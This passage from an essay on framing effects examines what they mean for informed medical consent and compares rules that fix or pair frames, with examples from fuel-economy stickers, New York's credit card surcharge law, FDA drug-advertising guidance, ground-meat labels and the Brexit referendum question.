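Blumenthal-Barby compares a preference induced in this way to one implanted by a meddling neurosurgeon, and doubts that it is really the patient's own. The comparison is rather strong for a leaflet, which leaves the patient free to reconsider. Blumenthal-Barby also notes that, on some accounts of autonomy, even an implanted preference might count as the person's own if the person identifies with it. By that standard, the 20 patients may differ. After learning about both leaflets, some might be content with what they chose, while others might feel that the hospital had decided for them.

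### Frame-dependence and ignorance

Chwang thinks Hanna takes framing effects too seriously and Cohen doesn't take them seriously enough. Chwang also thinks both mistakes are easier to see if we compare a patient whose choice depends on the frame with one who doesn't know the facts.

1. Ignorance of important facts invalidates consent to medical treatment.
2. It does so because the stakes are high and because doctors know far more than patients can be expected to find out.
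3. Both reasons apply equally to a patient whose choice depends on the frame.

So frame-dependence invalidates consent wherever ignorance does. The third premise needs the most defence. On the stakes, Chwang argues that people who can't reason consistently choose less autonomously, as do people who lack relevant facts. On expertise, an obvious difficulty is that doctors aren't experts on framing and respond to frames themselves. Chwang replies that someone on the medical team ought to have this expertise, even if the surgeon doesn't. Similarly, someone must be able to explain the risks of an MRI scanner, but it needn't be the technician who operates it.

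The comparison also suggests a remedy. A doctor who never mentioned a serious risk can't normally defend the operation by saying the patient would have agreed anyway. The doctor has to explain the risk and then ask. Similarly, Chwang says it isn't enough that a patient would have agreed if they had been immune to framing effects. It is hard to find out whether that is true, and the patient who actually signed was not immune.

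Under Chwang's own test, the patient must agree under the frame the doctor used and must be disposed to agree under any alternative frame. In the notation of the previous section, *c*(*A*, *f*) must be surgery for every frame *f* in *F*, so the choice of a patient who passes does not depend on the frame. Of the 100 patients, 60 pass because they would accept surgery after reading either leaflet. The 20 who would accept it only after reading the survival leaflet do not pass.

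This protects people from operations they might not want, but it doesn't stop them from refusing one and regretting it. We supposed earlier that 12 of those 20 would want surgery on careful reflection. If the hospital can't help them reach a stable answer, then on a strict reading of the test it doesn't have their valid consent, and they go without the operation. Chwang allows for a more lenient reading. Some research volunteers still believe that a trial will benefit them after researchers explain that it won't, and perhaps researchers owe them only an honest attempt to explain. Doctors might owe no more than that to patients whose choices still depend on the frame.

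The comparison with ignorance has a deeper problem. A doctor can supply the fact an ignorant patient lacks, but a frame-dependent patient may already have every fact and still have values too imprecise to favour either treatment, like the patient choosing between surgery and radiation in an earlier section. Either choice would be reasonable for that person, yet Chwang's test would still invalidate their consent, and further explanation might not change anything.

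Chwang considers the related objection that the words "survival" and "mortality" might change what people value, and replies that changing one's values because of a word is irrational. That reply doesn't apply to a patient with imprecise values, who hasn't changed them. Responding to the wording can also be rational, since a surgeon's choice of frame may convey an unspoken recommendation.

### Consent without a remedy

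Director doubts that doctors can reliably remove framing effects, but argues that respect for consent wouldn't require them to. On this view, framing can't be deception because equivalent frames contain the same information, and speakers don't have to reveal why they chose a frame. Director imagines a furniture seller who says that 90% of couches of a certain model last over five years, knowing that this will sell more couches than saying that 10% don't. The customer's consent to the sale seems valid, even though the seller didn't disclose the technique.

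Whether framing is manipulation depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some define it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, and others as a kind of pressure. Framing may count as manipulation on either definition, but Director objects that both also cover much harmless behaviour. A third group defines manipulation as tricking someone into a false belief. Director replies that a doctor who uses the survival frame to persuade a patient that surgery is right for them hasn't done this if the belief is true.

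Director gives a similar answer to the charge that framing undermines autonomy. If a choice is autonomous when it fits the person's desires, a well-chosen frame can make it more autonomous. If a choice is autonomous when coercion, or anything like it, played no part in it, a frame is too weak an influence to undermine that autonomy.

Even if framing is always manipulative and always somewhat wrong, Director says, the wrong is the same whichever frame the doctor uses. It therefore doesn't affect which frame to choose, and the doctor should use the one that benefits the patient. Director tests this on a case from the philosopher Robert Noggle, in which a man on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people and uses the opportunity to bump a rival for a job out of the door. In Director's view, the case shows only that we shouldn't nudge people into harm.

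The cancelling argument still assumes that a surgeon who mentions the survival rate out of habit acts as wrongly as one who mentions it to get the patient to sign, but the two sides disagree about exactly that. It also leaves out a third case, the surgeon who states the odds and openly recommends the operation.

Director's reply about trickery has another gap, because it addresses only the patient's final belief. A false belief about the numbers might lead a patient to the true conclusion that surgery suits them.

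### When the two frames convey different numbers

Yeo argues that choosing a frame for its effect is presumptively wrong if patients read "10 die" as "at least 10 die", as many of Mandel's participants said they read such numbers. Doctors have a duty to tell patients a treatment's survival and mortality rates precisely, and a doctor who gave only one frame would then mislead them with a true sentence. Director's point that equivalent frames can't deceive by definition doesn't answer this, because how patients understand a doctor's words doesn't depend on a definition.

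Yeo notes in BMJ's *How treatment framing can mislead* (2024) that one frame may mislead patients more than the other, so one can be permissible when the other isn't. Yeo would still allow a doctor to use a misleading frame if it is needed to prevent great harm or greatly increase the patient's autonomy, if it works reasonably well, and if no honest method would work as well. The last condition is hard to meet, because a doctor can usually argue for the treatment instead.

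Al (2025), in *Is framing of treatment options misleading?*, questions whether the evidence applies to treatment decisions. Mandel asked about hypothetical programmes for groups of people, not about an operation participants might have themselves. Yeo accepts that the evidence is disputed but thinks a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify adding the word "exactly", because doing so takes a doctor almost no effort.

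That is good practical advice, but it doesn't settle the original question. Some patients may understand that exactly 10 in 100 die and still answer differently when the wording changes. Yeo accepts that the argument doesn't cover these patients, since it counts against framing only to the extent that the numbers mislead.

### A bicycle, an operation and an adviser

Chwang imagines someone who buys a bicycle after the seller says that 90% of its riders are satisfied, but who wouldn't have bought it if told that 10% are dissatisfied. The table compares this buyer with the surgery patient and with an adviser who deliberately picks the frame that leads to the better outcome. Cohen and Yeo write about doctors, so the table's bicycle entries for them extend their arguments to a new case.

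| | Bicycle buyer | Surgery patient | Adviser who picks the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | Not covered, if a sale doesn't require informed consent | Consent doesn't settle whether the surgeon may operate | May steer towards the medically better option |
| Cohen | Valid | Valid | Often permitted, for the patient's benefit |
| Chwang | Valid | Invalid if the patient would refuse under another frame | Not permitted in medicine |
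| Director | Valid | Valid | Permitted, perhaps required, if it serves what the patient wants |
| Yeo | Seller has no medical duty of disclosure | Doubtful if the patient misreads the number | Presumptively wrong, with narrow exceptions |

None of them gives a reason to cancel the bicycle sale. Director infers that the patient's consent is valid too, because consent is the same thing in a shop and a hospital, even though doctors have an extra duty to benefit their patients. Chwang thinks two differences block this inference. A decision about surgery usually has much higher stakes, so it matters more that the patient makes it autonomously. It is also harder for a patient to compare surgery with watchful waiting than for a buyer to compare cycling with taking the bus. A doctor can easily make the medical comparison, and the burden of doing so is small relative to the benefit to the patient.

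Director objects that neither high stakes nor unequal expertise is special to medicine. Buying a house is a high-stakes decision, estate agents and loan officers know more than their clients, and plenty of medical decisions are minor. This is a good reason not to draw the line between medicine and commerce. It doesn't show that stakes and expertise are irrelevant, because we could equally conclude that house buyers deserve more protection from framing.

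A patient doesn't need medical training to work out that 10% die if 90% survive, but they probably don't know that the wording affects people's decisions, or in which direction. A hospital that has tested both leaflets knows this. A patient also has much less reason to be on guard against a doctor than a buyer has to be on guard against a seller. The buyer expects the seller to describe the bicycle favorably and can discount what the seller says, as the students in the guessing game did once their partners were competing with them.

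The adviser is the hardest case, partly because "the better outcome" may differ between listeners. In the earlier example, an adviser who picks the survival leaflet leads more patients to the choice they would make on reflection, but also leads eight people into an operation they wouldn't want. Director's defence doesn't cover those eight, because it permits steering a patient only towards what that patient wants. Gelfand points out in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge* that surgeons often have to obtain consent before they can learn a patient's values. A surgeon who does know them well enough to tell which option is better could say so.

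Inarimori and Maeda (2026), in *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, note that a doctor may feel unable to recommend openly that a family forgo resuscitation, and may hint at it instead. They asked 167 people in Japan to imagine deciding for an elderly mother in a coma. When the doctor mentioned that resuscitation might make her suffer more, 79% declined it, compared with 53% when the doctor mentioned that it might prolong her life slightly. The two versions give different facts, so they are not equivalence frames, but the result shows how far a hint might sway a family that doesn't recognize it.

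Patients may mind this more than the doctors expect. Director cites interviews with 21 people who generally approved of nudges that promote health, though some said they wouldn't like to discover that someone had led them to a decision without their noticing. Director would require doctors to disclose their use of framing if better evidence showed that secrecy damages trust. Gelfand suggests first asking patients whether they want to be nudged, and *Choosing how to decide* argues that if a patient gives informed agreement to a style of decision-making, this can make the nudges within it legitimate, much as consent makes hypnosis acceptable. Asking permission would answer the complaint about secrecy, but the doctor has to word that question too, and the patient's answer might depend on the wording.

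### What each view would require of a rule

Yeo could be satisfied with an output-level rule that requires doctors to write "exactly 10 in 100 die" or to give both numbers.

Cohen and Director would judge a frame by whether it helps the patient, which calls for an outcome-level rule. They would have reason to oppose a default-frame rule whenever it stopped a doctor from using the more helpful wording. Hanna's argument also tends to support an outcome-level rule. If a frame-dependent patient's consent can't settle whether to operate, no choice of wording will change that, and the obvious alternative is to consider the patient's welfare.

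Chwang's test is the most demanding, because nobody can tell from a leaflet whether its reader would have agreed after reading a different one. Chwang doesn't think printing every frame would be enough, so a hospital would have to change how patients make the decision. The rule would also have to specify whom it covers. Chwang would apply it to surgeons and not to bicycle sellers, but a mortgage adviser, who knows more than the client and whose advice could lead them to lose their home, resembles both in some ways.

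## Rules that name one permitted frame

A default-frame rule permits only one frame for a given kind of fact. A hospital might, for example, require its surgeons always to state how many patients die and never how many survive, so that they can't choose whichever wording gets more patients to consent. Such a rule is easy to check, and once patients know about it, the wording no longer carries a hidden recommendation.

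A rule that permits only one frame requires someone to choose it. Both frames are true, so the choice can't be based on truth, and "neutral" has too many meanings to be much help. The rule could require the wording people normally use, the wording the listener used, the wording that causes the fewest factual mistakes, the wording that serves the speaker's interests least, or the same wording for every option.

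### Custom and the listener's own wording

Listeners read little into customary wording, so it won't alarm patients who have never heard of the rule. Surgeons would also need little training to follow the rule.

But a wording can become customary without anyone checking whether people understand it. American car buyers are used to miles per gallon, which leads many of them to misjudge how much fuel a more efficient car will save. Many other countries state the fuel a car uses over a fixed distance, such as litres per 100 kilometres, so custom would support opposite rules in different countries.

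A speaker can instead use the frame in the listener's question. If a patient asks "How likely am I to die?", the surgeon answers "10%", and if the patient asks about surviving, the surgeon answers "90%". The patient gets a direct answer, and the surgeon doesn't introduce a frame.

If the rule is to repeat the patient's frame, two patients with the same illness would hear different figures because of how they happened to ask. If the framing affects their decisions, one might have the operation and the other might not. The clinic can also still get the frame it prefers, because a patient who has just read a brochure about survival will probably ask about survival. Language models already tend to give more cautious advice when a user asks about the chance of failure, and repeating the user's frame would not correct that. The rule also doesn't specify a frame for a printed leaflet, or for a patient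 who only asks "Is it safe?"

### The frame that causes the fewest mistakes

A regulator could test how well people understand each frame and require the one that leads to the fewest errors. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require a view about what people ought to choose. Fuel economy is a good example, because the amount of fuel a car burns doesn't depend on anyone's values.

Duke Today (2008) quotes Richard Larrick, who studied the problem with Jack Soll, as saying that few people appreciate that going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves more fuel than going from 25 to 50. A car that gets *M* miles per gallon uses 100/*M* gallons per 100 miles, so the first change saves 5 gallons per 100 miles and the second saves 2.

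| Change in miles per gallon | Gallons per 100 miles before | Gallons per 100 miles after | Gallons saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 25 to 50 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both changes halve the fuel used, but half of 10 gallons is more than half of 4. Each extra mile per gallon saves less fuel than the one before. Going from 10 to 11 miles per gallon saves about 0.9 gallons per 100 miles, while going from 50 to 51 saves about 0.04. Miles per gallon and gallons per 100 miles are equivalent, since either can be calculated from the other, but people who compare cars by subtracting one mileage from another misjudge how much fuel they would save.

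In one experiment, Larrick and Soll asked people how a town should cut its fuel use. It could replace 100 vehicles that got 15 miles per gallon with ones that got 19, or 100 that got 34 with ones that got 44. The first plan saves about 14,000 gallons a year and the second about 6,700. Only 25% of people chose the first plan when they saw miles per gallon alone, compared with 64% when they also saw gallons per 100 miles. Because the people in the second group saw both measures, the result supports adding gallons per 100 miles but doesn't show that removing miles per gallon would help.

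The US government has also added a measure of fuel consumption to new-car stickers without removing miles per gallon. As of July 2026, the federal regulations in eCFR's *Fuel Economy Labeling* require the sticker on a new petrol car to give its miles per gallon in the city, on the highway and combined, with its fuel consumption in "gallons per 100 miles" below the combined figure. Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* notes that the consumption figure is less prominent.

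The sticker therefore follows a default-frame rule for fuel costs but not for fuel use. If a car costs more to fuel than the average new vehicle, the sticker must read "You spend $x more in fuel costs over 5 years", followed by the comparison with the average. For every other car it must read "You save $x". The regulations also fix the point of comparison, so the manufacturer can't state the savings relative to a car that uses much more fuel.

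The frame that causes the fewest mistakes can depend on what the reader wants to know. Macmillan Learning notes that miles per gallon is useful to a driver who wants to get home before refuelling. A driver with two gallons left in a car that gets 25 miles per gallon can easily work out that it will go 50 miles, which takes more effort from "4 gallons per 100 miles". Regulators can reasonably assume that someone reading a window sticker is choosing a car, but a chatbot might be asked which car to choose or how far one can go on the fuel left.

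Counting mistakes also can't decide between survival and mortality figures if patients understand both equally well.

### The frame that suits the speaker least

Speakers with something to gain tend to pick the frame that helps them, but a rule can require the opposite frame. For example, a clinic that earns money from operations would have to give the death rate rather than the survival rate. Listeners then wouldn't have to remember to discount a sales pitch. New York's law on credit card charges had a similar aim, though its history shows that such a rule can be hard to write and defend.

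Shops pay a fee whenever a customer uses a credit card, and some pass it on. Suppose a haircut costs $10 in cash and $10.30 by card. The shop can treat $10.30 as the regular price and offer a 30-cent discount for cash, or treat $10 as the regular price and add a 30-cent surcharge for cards. Customers pay the same amounts either way, but as Tushnet (2013) notes, they tend to see a surcharge as a loss or penalty. In *Behavioral Economics Amicus* (2016), a brief to the Supreme Court, behavioural economists argued that laws against surcharges restrict how shops frame the cost of using a card, and that this framing affects what people buy.

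#### From a banned description to a required price

Congress banned card surcharges in 1976 but allowed discounts for cash. When the federal ban lapsed in 1984, New York copied it, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. Fahey (2018), writing for New York's highest court in *Expressions Hair Design v Schneiderman*, explains that Congress wanted customers to see at least the highest price they might have to pay. Otherwise a low price might draw them into a shop, where they would learn of the surcharge only at the till and be embarrassed to back out. Shops usually prefer to advertise the lower price, so the law required the frame that suited them less.

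New York didn't copy the federal definition of "regular price", which had made clear that a shop could post a cash price and a card price side by side, so people could disagree about what the state's law prohibited. In 2013, several businesses challenged the law because they wanted to put up signs such as "$10, plus 3% if you pay by card", and the trial judge ruled in their favour. Steptoe's *Judge Rakoff enjoins New York law against credit card surcharges* quotes the judge's example of a shop that charges $100 in cash and $102 by card. The shop risked prosecution if it told customers about a 2% surcharge, but not if it offered them $2 off for cash.

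An appeals court reversed that decision in 2015. It held that the law regulated pricing, which is conduct, and so didn't raise a free speech question. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), all eight Supreme Court justices who took part voted to set aside the appeals court's judgment, according to SCOTUSblog. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five of them, held that the law regulated speech because it restricted how a shop could communicate the price of a haircut but didn't limit what the shop could charge.

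The Supreme Court left the appeals court to decide whether the law was unconstitutional, which depended partly on what kind of speech rule it was. NCLC's *Supreme Court’s March 29 Ruling in Expressions Hair Design* explains that American courts treat two kinds of rule differently. A government that restricts truthful commercial speech has to show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and fits it reasonably well, but the test is much easier if the government only makes a business disclose uncontroversial facts. A default-frame rule usually does both, because it requires one true sentence and forbids another.

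The appeals court asked New York's highest court what the state's law required. Fahey, writing for the majority, answered in October 2018 that a shop complies if, and only if, it posts the total card price in dollars and cents. A sign that gives only "$10, plus 30 cents for cards" is still illegal, but a shop that posts the $10.30 price may call the extra 30 cents a surcharge, an additional fee or anything else. The businesses dropped their case in January 2019. According to WLF's *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2019), this was probably because the new interpretation restricted them far less. The case ended without a final ruling on whether the state could have banned the surcharge frame altogether.

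New York has since rewritten the law, with effect from 11 February 2024 (Katten, *New York will soon require merchants to provide additional credit card surcharge*). A shop that adds a surcharge must now clearly post the total card price, and the surcharge can't exceed what the card company charges the shop (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 518*). The shop may post the cash price alongside. A civil penalty of up to $500 per violation has replaced the prison sentence. Newsday's *Musings* still described the law in these terms in August 2026.

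Other states are regulating the charge itself. PYMNTS's *States Step Up Scrutiny of Surcharges, Junk Fees and Interchange Fees* (2026) reports that Louisiana has banned retailers from adding debit card surcharges, and that New Jersey has considered banning surcharges entirely. If such a ban still lets shops charge the same two prices and call the difference a discount, it will have the same weakness as New York's old law.

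#### Whose interest counts

Fahey's opinion also gives a reason unrelated to the shop's interest: customers shouldn't have to do arithmetic. This is a good reason to forbid "$47.85, plus 3%", but a weak one to forbid "$10, plus 30 cents". A better reason to forbid the second is that a customer passing the window may notice the $10 and miss the 30 cents.

It is also hard to say which frame was against the speaker's interest. Shops wanted to advertise the lower price, but WLF notes that many also wanted customers to know what cards cost them. New York allowed the "cash discount" frame, which was inconvenient for the shops. Card companies have reason to prefer that frame to "card surcharge" because they earn fees when people use cards.

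Hospitals have the same difficulty. A surgeon paid per operation gains when patients accept, while an insurer saves money when they refuse. If the rule requires each to use the frame that least serves their interests, the surgeon must give the death rate and the insurer the survival rate, so the patient will hear both frames even though both followed the same rule.

A rule requiring the frame that suits the speaker least protects listeners from a speaker who is trying to mislead them, but it can leave them worse off when their interests coincide with the speaker's. A clinic that profits from surgery would have to use the mortality leaflet, which in the earlier example leads 12 patients in 100 to refuse an operation they would want on reflection.

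### The same frame for every option

A leaflet that says "10% die" about surgery and "everyone survives treatment" about radiation exaggerates surgery's disadvantage, because it mentions death only for surgery. A rule could require the same frame for both, so that patients compare either 10 deaths per 100 patients with none, or 90 survivors with 100.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that companies advertising medicines to the public use the same format for the drug's results and the placebo's. If 9 in 10 patients had moderate relief on a drug and 3 in 10 had it on a placebo, the company can report those figures or "90%" and "30%", but it shouldn't mix the two formats. The FDA also recommends the same denominator throughout, so that readers don't have to compare 1 in 50 with 3 in 100. These recommendations are in *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in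 Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023), a guidance document that isn't binding, so companies can use another approach that complies with the law.

The need for consistency doesn't determine which frame a rule should require. The disease problem and the lung cancer experiment both described their options consistently, and people still chose differently when the frame changed. Requiring one frame can prevent a lopsided comparison, but the rule-maker needs some other reason for choosing a survival or mortality frame.

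Consistency isn't always possible either. If one treatment's main danger is death and the other's is chronic pain, describing both by their death rates will make the second look harmless, while describing both by their rates of chronic pain could hide the main danger of the first.

### Absolute and relative figures in drug advertising

The FDA's guidance also recommends that companies give the probability of a benefit or side effect in absolute terms, such as "57 out of 100" or "57%". If they also use a relative figure, they should put the absolute ones right next to it and make them equally prominent. In one of the FDA's examples, 1% of patients on a drug had a stroke, compared with 2% of the control group. The company may advertise a 50% reduction in the risk of stroke, provided that it gives the 1% and 2% too.

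The FDA's main reason is that people find relative figures harder to understand and may think the drug works better than it does. This is again an argument for the frame that causes the fewest mistakes, but the choice is only partly between equivalent frames. By itself, "reduces the risk by 50%" leaves out the baseline risk, so requiring absolute figures mostly adds missing information. The usual rules against misleading people could justify that requirement without any theory of framing.

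Once the reader has both rates, the 50% adds no information, so the presentations with and without it are equivalent. The FDA lets companies print it, even though it may be the number that readers remember. Companies may also use either "57 out of 100" or "57%", as long as they are consistent. The guidance is therefore strictest about figures that omit information and more relaxed about choices that only affect wording.

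### Which outcome counts as the event

A company that reports only absolute figures still has to decide what to count. "99% of patients on the drug had no stroke, compared with 98% of the control group" is as absolute as the version that counts strokes. The FDA's guidance doesn't settle this in general, but it comes closest on serious risks, where the FDA advises companies not to focus attention on how unlikely the risk is. It recommends removing "only" from a statement that "only 2%" of patients had bleeding serious enough to put them in hospital. The same advice may well count against saying that 98% had no such bleeding.

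A regulator could require speakers to state how often the bad outcome occurs, but which outcome is bad depends on the listener. Pregnancy is a failure for a contraceptive but a success for a fertility treatment. A rule would need to specify which outcome to report for each kind of product, and it would still be hard to apply where people disagree about which outcome they want.

The size of a relative change depends on which outcome is counted. When the rate of strokes falls from 2% to 1%, strokes fall by 50%, but the share of people who avoid a stroke rises by about 1%, from 98% to 99%. The absolute change is one percentage point in both cases.

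In 1958, the Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed counting the people who have the bad outcome if a treatment makes it rarer, and the people who avoid it if a treatment makes it more common (Huitfeldt 2022, *Mindel C. Sheps*). A vaccine can only prevent polio in people who would otherwise get it. If the vaccine never causes polio, the percentage fall in cases is the share of those people it protects, whereas the percentage rise in people without polio has no such interpretation. A harm such as smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have survived, so Sheps would measure the percentage fall in survivors.

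The two summaries are equivalent as descriptions of the trial, but they can lead to very different predictions when a doctor applies them to a patient whose risk differs from that of the participants. Suppose the patient has a 10% risk of stroke, and the trial found that the drug reduced the risk from 2% to 1%. If the drug halves everyone's risk, the patient's risk falls to 5%. But if it multiplies everyone's chance of avoiding a stroke by 99/98, the patient's chance rises from 90% to about 90.9%, leaving a risk of about 9.1%.

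Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, show that Sheps's choice gives the right prediction under certain assumptions. For a beneficial drug, these include that the drug never causes the outcome it is meant to prevent, that the same share of people respond to it in both groups, and that response is unrelated to a person's risk without treatment. They call some of these assumptions strong. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) points out that the choice of event can also change which group seems to benefit more. If a treatment cuts deaths from 2% to 1% in one group and from 20% to 12% in another, deaths fall by a larger percentage in the first group (50% against 40%), but survival rises by a larger percentage in the second (10% against about 1%).

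Sheps's rule would make a poor default frame for advertising. Suppose a drug cuts the rate of strokes from 2% to 1% but raises the rate of serious bleeding from 1% to 2%. A company that followed the rule would announce that the drug halves strokes, but would report the harm as a fall of about 1% in the share of patients without serious bleeding. The benefit would sound about 50 times as large as the harm, although both affect the same number of patients. Sheps wanted a good way to measure a treatment's effect, and the best frame for that purpose can be the most flattering one for a seller.

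#### More than two outcomes

"90% survive" has a single complement because every patient either survives or dies. Suppose instead that of 100 patients, 75 recover fully, 15 survive with a disability and 10 die. A surgeon could truthfully say that 90 survive, that 75 recover fully or that 85 avoid disability. Each statement has its own complement, and a patient told only one of these figures could not work out the other two. Three outcomes can be divided into two groups in three ways, and *n* outcomes in 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1 ways, so a treatment with five possible outcomes has 15 such divisions.

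A rule that requires the death rate picks one of these divisions and allows the surgeon to leave out the disability rate, which the patient can't work out by subtraction. One of the FDA's examples shows how much the choice of division can matter. In a trial, 54% of patients on a drug had moderate relief and 19% had complete relief, compared with 28% and 2% on a placebo. The drug's rate is about twice the placebo's for moderate relief and more than nine times the placebo's for complete relief. The company in the example sensibly reports both, but a rule that allowed only one success rate would have to specify which kind of relief to count.

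### Which way a fixed frame pushes people

Even a rule that specifies the event correctly does not stop some listeners' choices from depending on the frame. In the 100-patient example, surgeons with different framing habits would lead some of the 20 frame-dependent patients to choose the operation and others to decline it. Under a rule that fixes the frame, all 20 would make the same choice.

Whoever writes the rule has more influence than any one surgeon had. A national regulator, or a company whose chatbot answers millions of medical questions, could shift many decisions in one direction by picking a single word. When surgeons follow their own habits, their effects on the overall result partly cancel out and nobody controls it, although this doesn't help a patient who would have decided differently with another surgeon.

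A fixed frame has the advantage that people can find out which way it sways decisions. After testing both leaflets, the hospital can tell patients that 20 fewer people in 100 accept surgery when the leaflet is worded in terms of deaths. It could also ask surgeons to spend more time with patients who refuse. But the hospital can't work out from the test which leaflet to make compulsory. Either one leads some of those 20 people to a decision they wouldn't make on reflection, and an inspector who reads only the leaflet can't tell who they are.

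## Rules that require several frames

A both-frames rule requires complementary descriptions to appear together, so a leaflet that includes "90 in 100 survive" must also include "10 in 100 die". The hardest part of writing a default-frame rule is deciding which of two true sentences everyone should read, and a both-frames rule avoids that decision. Inspectors can check both kinds of rule equally easily.

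Giving both figures also corrects a misreading that a single figure allows. Someone who takes numbers as minimums will understand that at least 90 of 100 patients survive and at least 10 die, which is possible only if exactly 90 survive and exactly 10 die.

### Lean and fat on the same label

The United States has a rule of this kind for ground meat. The Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Nutrition Labeling of Single-Ingredient Products and Ground or Chopped Meat and Poultry* (2010) set out the conditions, effective March 2012. If ground meat isn't low in fat, a producer may state its lean percentage only with the fat percentage right next to it, in the same colour, size and type of lettering and on the same colour background. As of July 2026, eCFR's *Nutrient content claims for fat, fatty acids, and cholesterol content* has the same condition for ground poultry.

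Each requirement prevents producers from obeying the rule while defeating its purpose. If the two figures could appear apart, a producer could print "80% lean" on the front of the packet and "20% fat" underneath. The size requirement rules out fine print, and the colour requirements rule out pale grey letters on white. Requiring the same type stops a producer from setting "lean" in heavy capitals and "fat" in thin letters. The fuel-economy sticker is an example of a label that presents two measures unequally, because it displays gallons per 100 miles less prominently than miles per gallon.

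The rule covers most ground beef. "Low fat" means at most 3 grams of fat per reference serving, or a little under 3% of the weight of a 4-ounce portion. Ground beef may contain up to 30% fat.

The rule doesn't fix the order of the two percentages. The Wisconsin agriculture department's *Ground Beef Labeling Guidelines* (2001) had already allowed either order, giving "85% lean & 15% fat" as an example. During the federal consultation, one person proposed putting the fat percentage first and the lean percentage after it in smaller letters, so that shoppers wouldn't look only at "lean". The Food Safety and Inspection Service kept the lettering equal and left the order to producers.

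The rule also treats the two frames differently. A producer may print the fat percentage alone, but may print the lean percentage only alongside it, so "fat" is in effect the default frame. This design is sensible if the regulator is worried that sellers will choose the more flattering figure, because sellers are unlikely to print "20% fat" alone. One trade association made this point to the agency.

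A consumer organisation argued that the lean percentage was redundant because the fat percentage gave shoppers all the information they needed, and that many would read only the word "lean". Its survey data suggested that the label made people think the meat was low in fat. Surveys from trade associations suggested that people understood the two percentages and used them to choose. The agency sided with the trade associations, partly because shoppers had grown used to the labels. But shoppers can understand that 80% lean means 20% fat and still like the meat better because they read the word "lean", so the surveys the agency relied on don't show whether adding the fat percentage cancels the effect of the lean percentage.

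Under the same regulations, a product may be labelled simply "lean" only if it has less than 10 grams of fat per 100 grams and meets limits on saturated fat and cholesterol. Beef labelled "85% lean" has 15 grams of fat per 100 grams, so it could not be labelled "lean" without the percentage, even though the paired label is accurate.

### Advice to clinicians

Health bodies recommend something similar, but only as advice and without rules about lettering. NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, tells clinicians to use both positive and negative framing. In its example, treatment succeeds for 97 people out of 100 and fails for 3. It also suggests combining numbers with pictures so that people can see both framings at once.

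PIF, a British organisation for people who produce health information, gives an example that puts the bad outcome first. It mentions the 3 people in 100 who had a side effect and then the 97 who didn't. New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission uses the same order, saying that 60% of men who have surgery for prostate cancer will be impotent and 40% will not.

The three bodies also join the two halves of the statement differently. NICE's example uses "and", PIF's uses "but", and the New Zealand example starts a new sentence with "This means that". "But 97 did not" sounds reassuring, whereas "and 97 did not" only completes the count. If a rule requires both numbers but doesn't specify the words between them, a clinician can still emphasize one of them. The meat rule leaves much less room for this because the two percentages must appear side by side.

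### Remain or leave

The British referendum on membership of the European Union is an example of a both-frames rule applied to a question. The government's 2015 bill proposed the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". The Electoral Commission (2015), which has a legal duty to assess referendum questions, recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and changing the answers to "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". The government accepted the change.

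Voting "No" to remaining is the same act as voting "Leave", so the options did not change. The Commission objected that the question named only one of them and that "Yes" stood for keeping things as they were. It had met the same problem when it assessed an earlier bill in 2013. LSE's *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament about the wording of any referendum* quotes its finding that some perceived bias remained in every yes/no version it had tested. The Commission proposed two wordings that year because it had not had time to test the second fully. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2015) records that it considered the wording that named both options more neutral.

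The Commission defines a neutral question as one that doesn't mislead voters or encourage them to consider one answer more favourably than another. But its research consisted of 5 focus groups and 89 interviews, which can show how people regard a question but not how many would vote differently. It said the original question was not significantly leading, but it was concerned that campaigners and some of the public saw a bias and might not accept a vote to remain.

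Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* describes two polls that measured the effect by giving each half of the sample a different version of the question. In ICM's poll, staying in the EU led by 18 points with a yes/no question and by 10 when the question named both options. In ComRes's, the lead fell from 27 points to 18. Only 4 or 5 voters in 100 need to switch sides for a lead to fall by 8 or 9 points, and the half-samples were small. Even so, the lead fell by almost the same amount in both polls. Leave won in June 2016 by just under 4 points, but the polls took place a year earlier, before most people were paying attention, so they don't show that the wording decided the referendum.

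The polls show that the two questions would have had different effects, but they don't show which one was neutral. Someone who prefers the second has to argue that it treats the options evenly because it mentions both, although it still mentions "remain" first. Even treatment is one of the six meanings of neutrality set out earlier.

### Gigerenzer's case for giving both rates

Gigerenzer denies that a doctor has to choose between the survival frame and the mortality frame. The doctor can say that five years after surgery, 90% of patients are alive and 10% are dead. On Gigerenzer's account, a single frame influences patients because they take it as an unspoken recommendation. A doctor who wants to send a neutral message can therefore do so by giving both rates instead of selecting one.

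If framing affected patients only by hinting at what the doctor favours, giving both the survival and mortality rates would nearly be enough. This would be more reliable as a rule than as a habit, since patients can't infer anything from a doctor's decision to give both rates if every doctor has to. But a surgeon who favours the operation could still give the survival rate first, and a patient who noticed the order could infer that preference.

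Gigerenzer cites three studies as evidence that framing effects tend to disappear when people get full information. The first is Kühberger's 1995 experiment, described earlier, in which participants read that the sure programme would save 200 people and not save 400. The other two are Mandel (2001) and Kühberger and Tanner (2010).

Completing the description might help because the disease problem usually describes only one side of the sure programme's outcome, while it describes both possible outcomes of the gamble. The two versions of the problem differ in which side they leave out.

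Kühberger and Tanner took the opposite approach and removed parts of the gamble. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), Zhou, Liu and colleagues set out to replicate their study, which compared two explanations of the framing effect. Prospect theory gives an outcome of zero no value, so deleting "nobody will be saved" should make no difference. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people choose by the gist of the options. In the lives-saved version, the gist is a choice between saving some people for certain and perhaps saving nobody, so the same deletion should weaken the contrast. If fuzzy-trace theory is right, completing the sure programme works because its gist is no longer simply good or simply bad.

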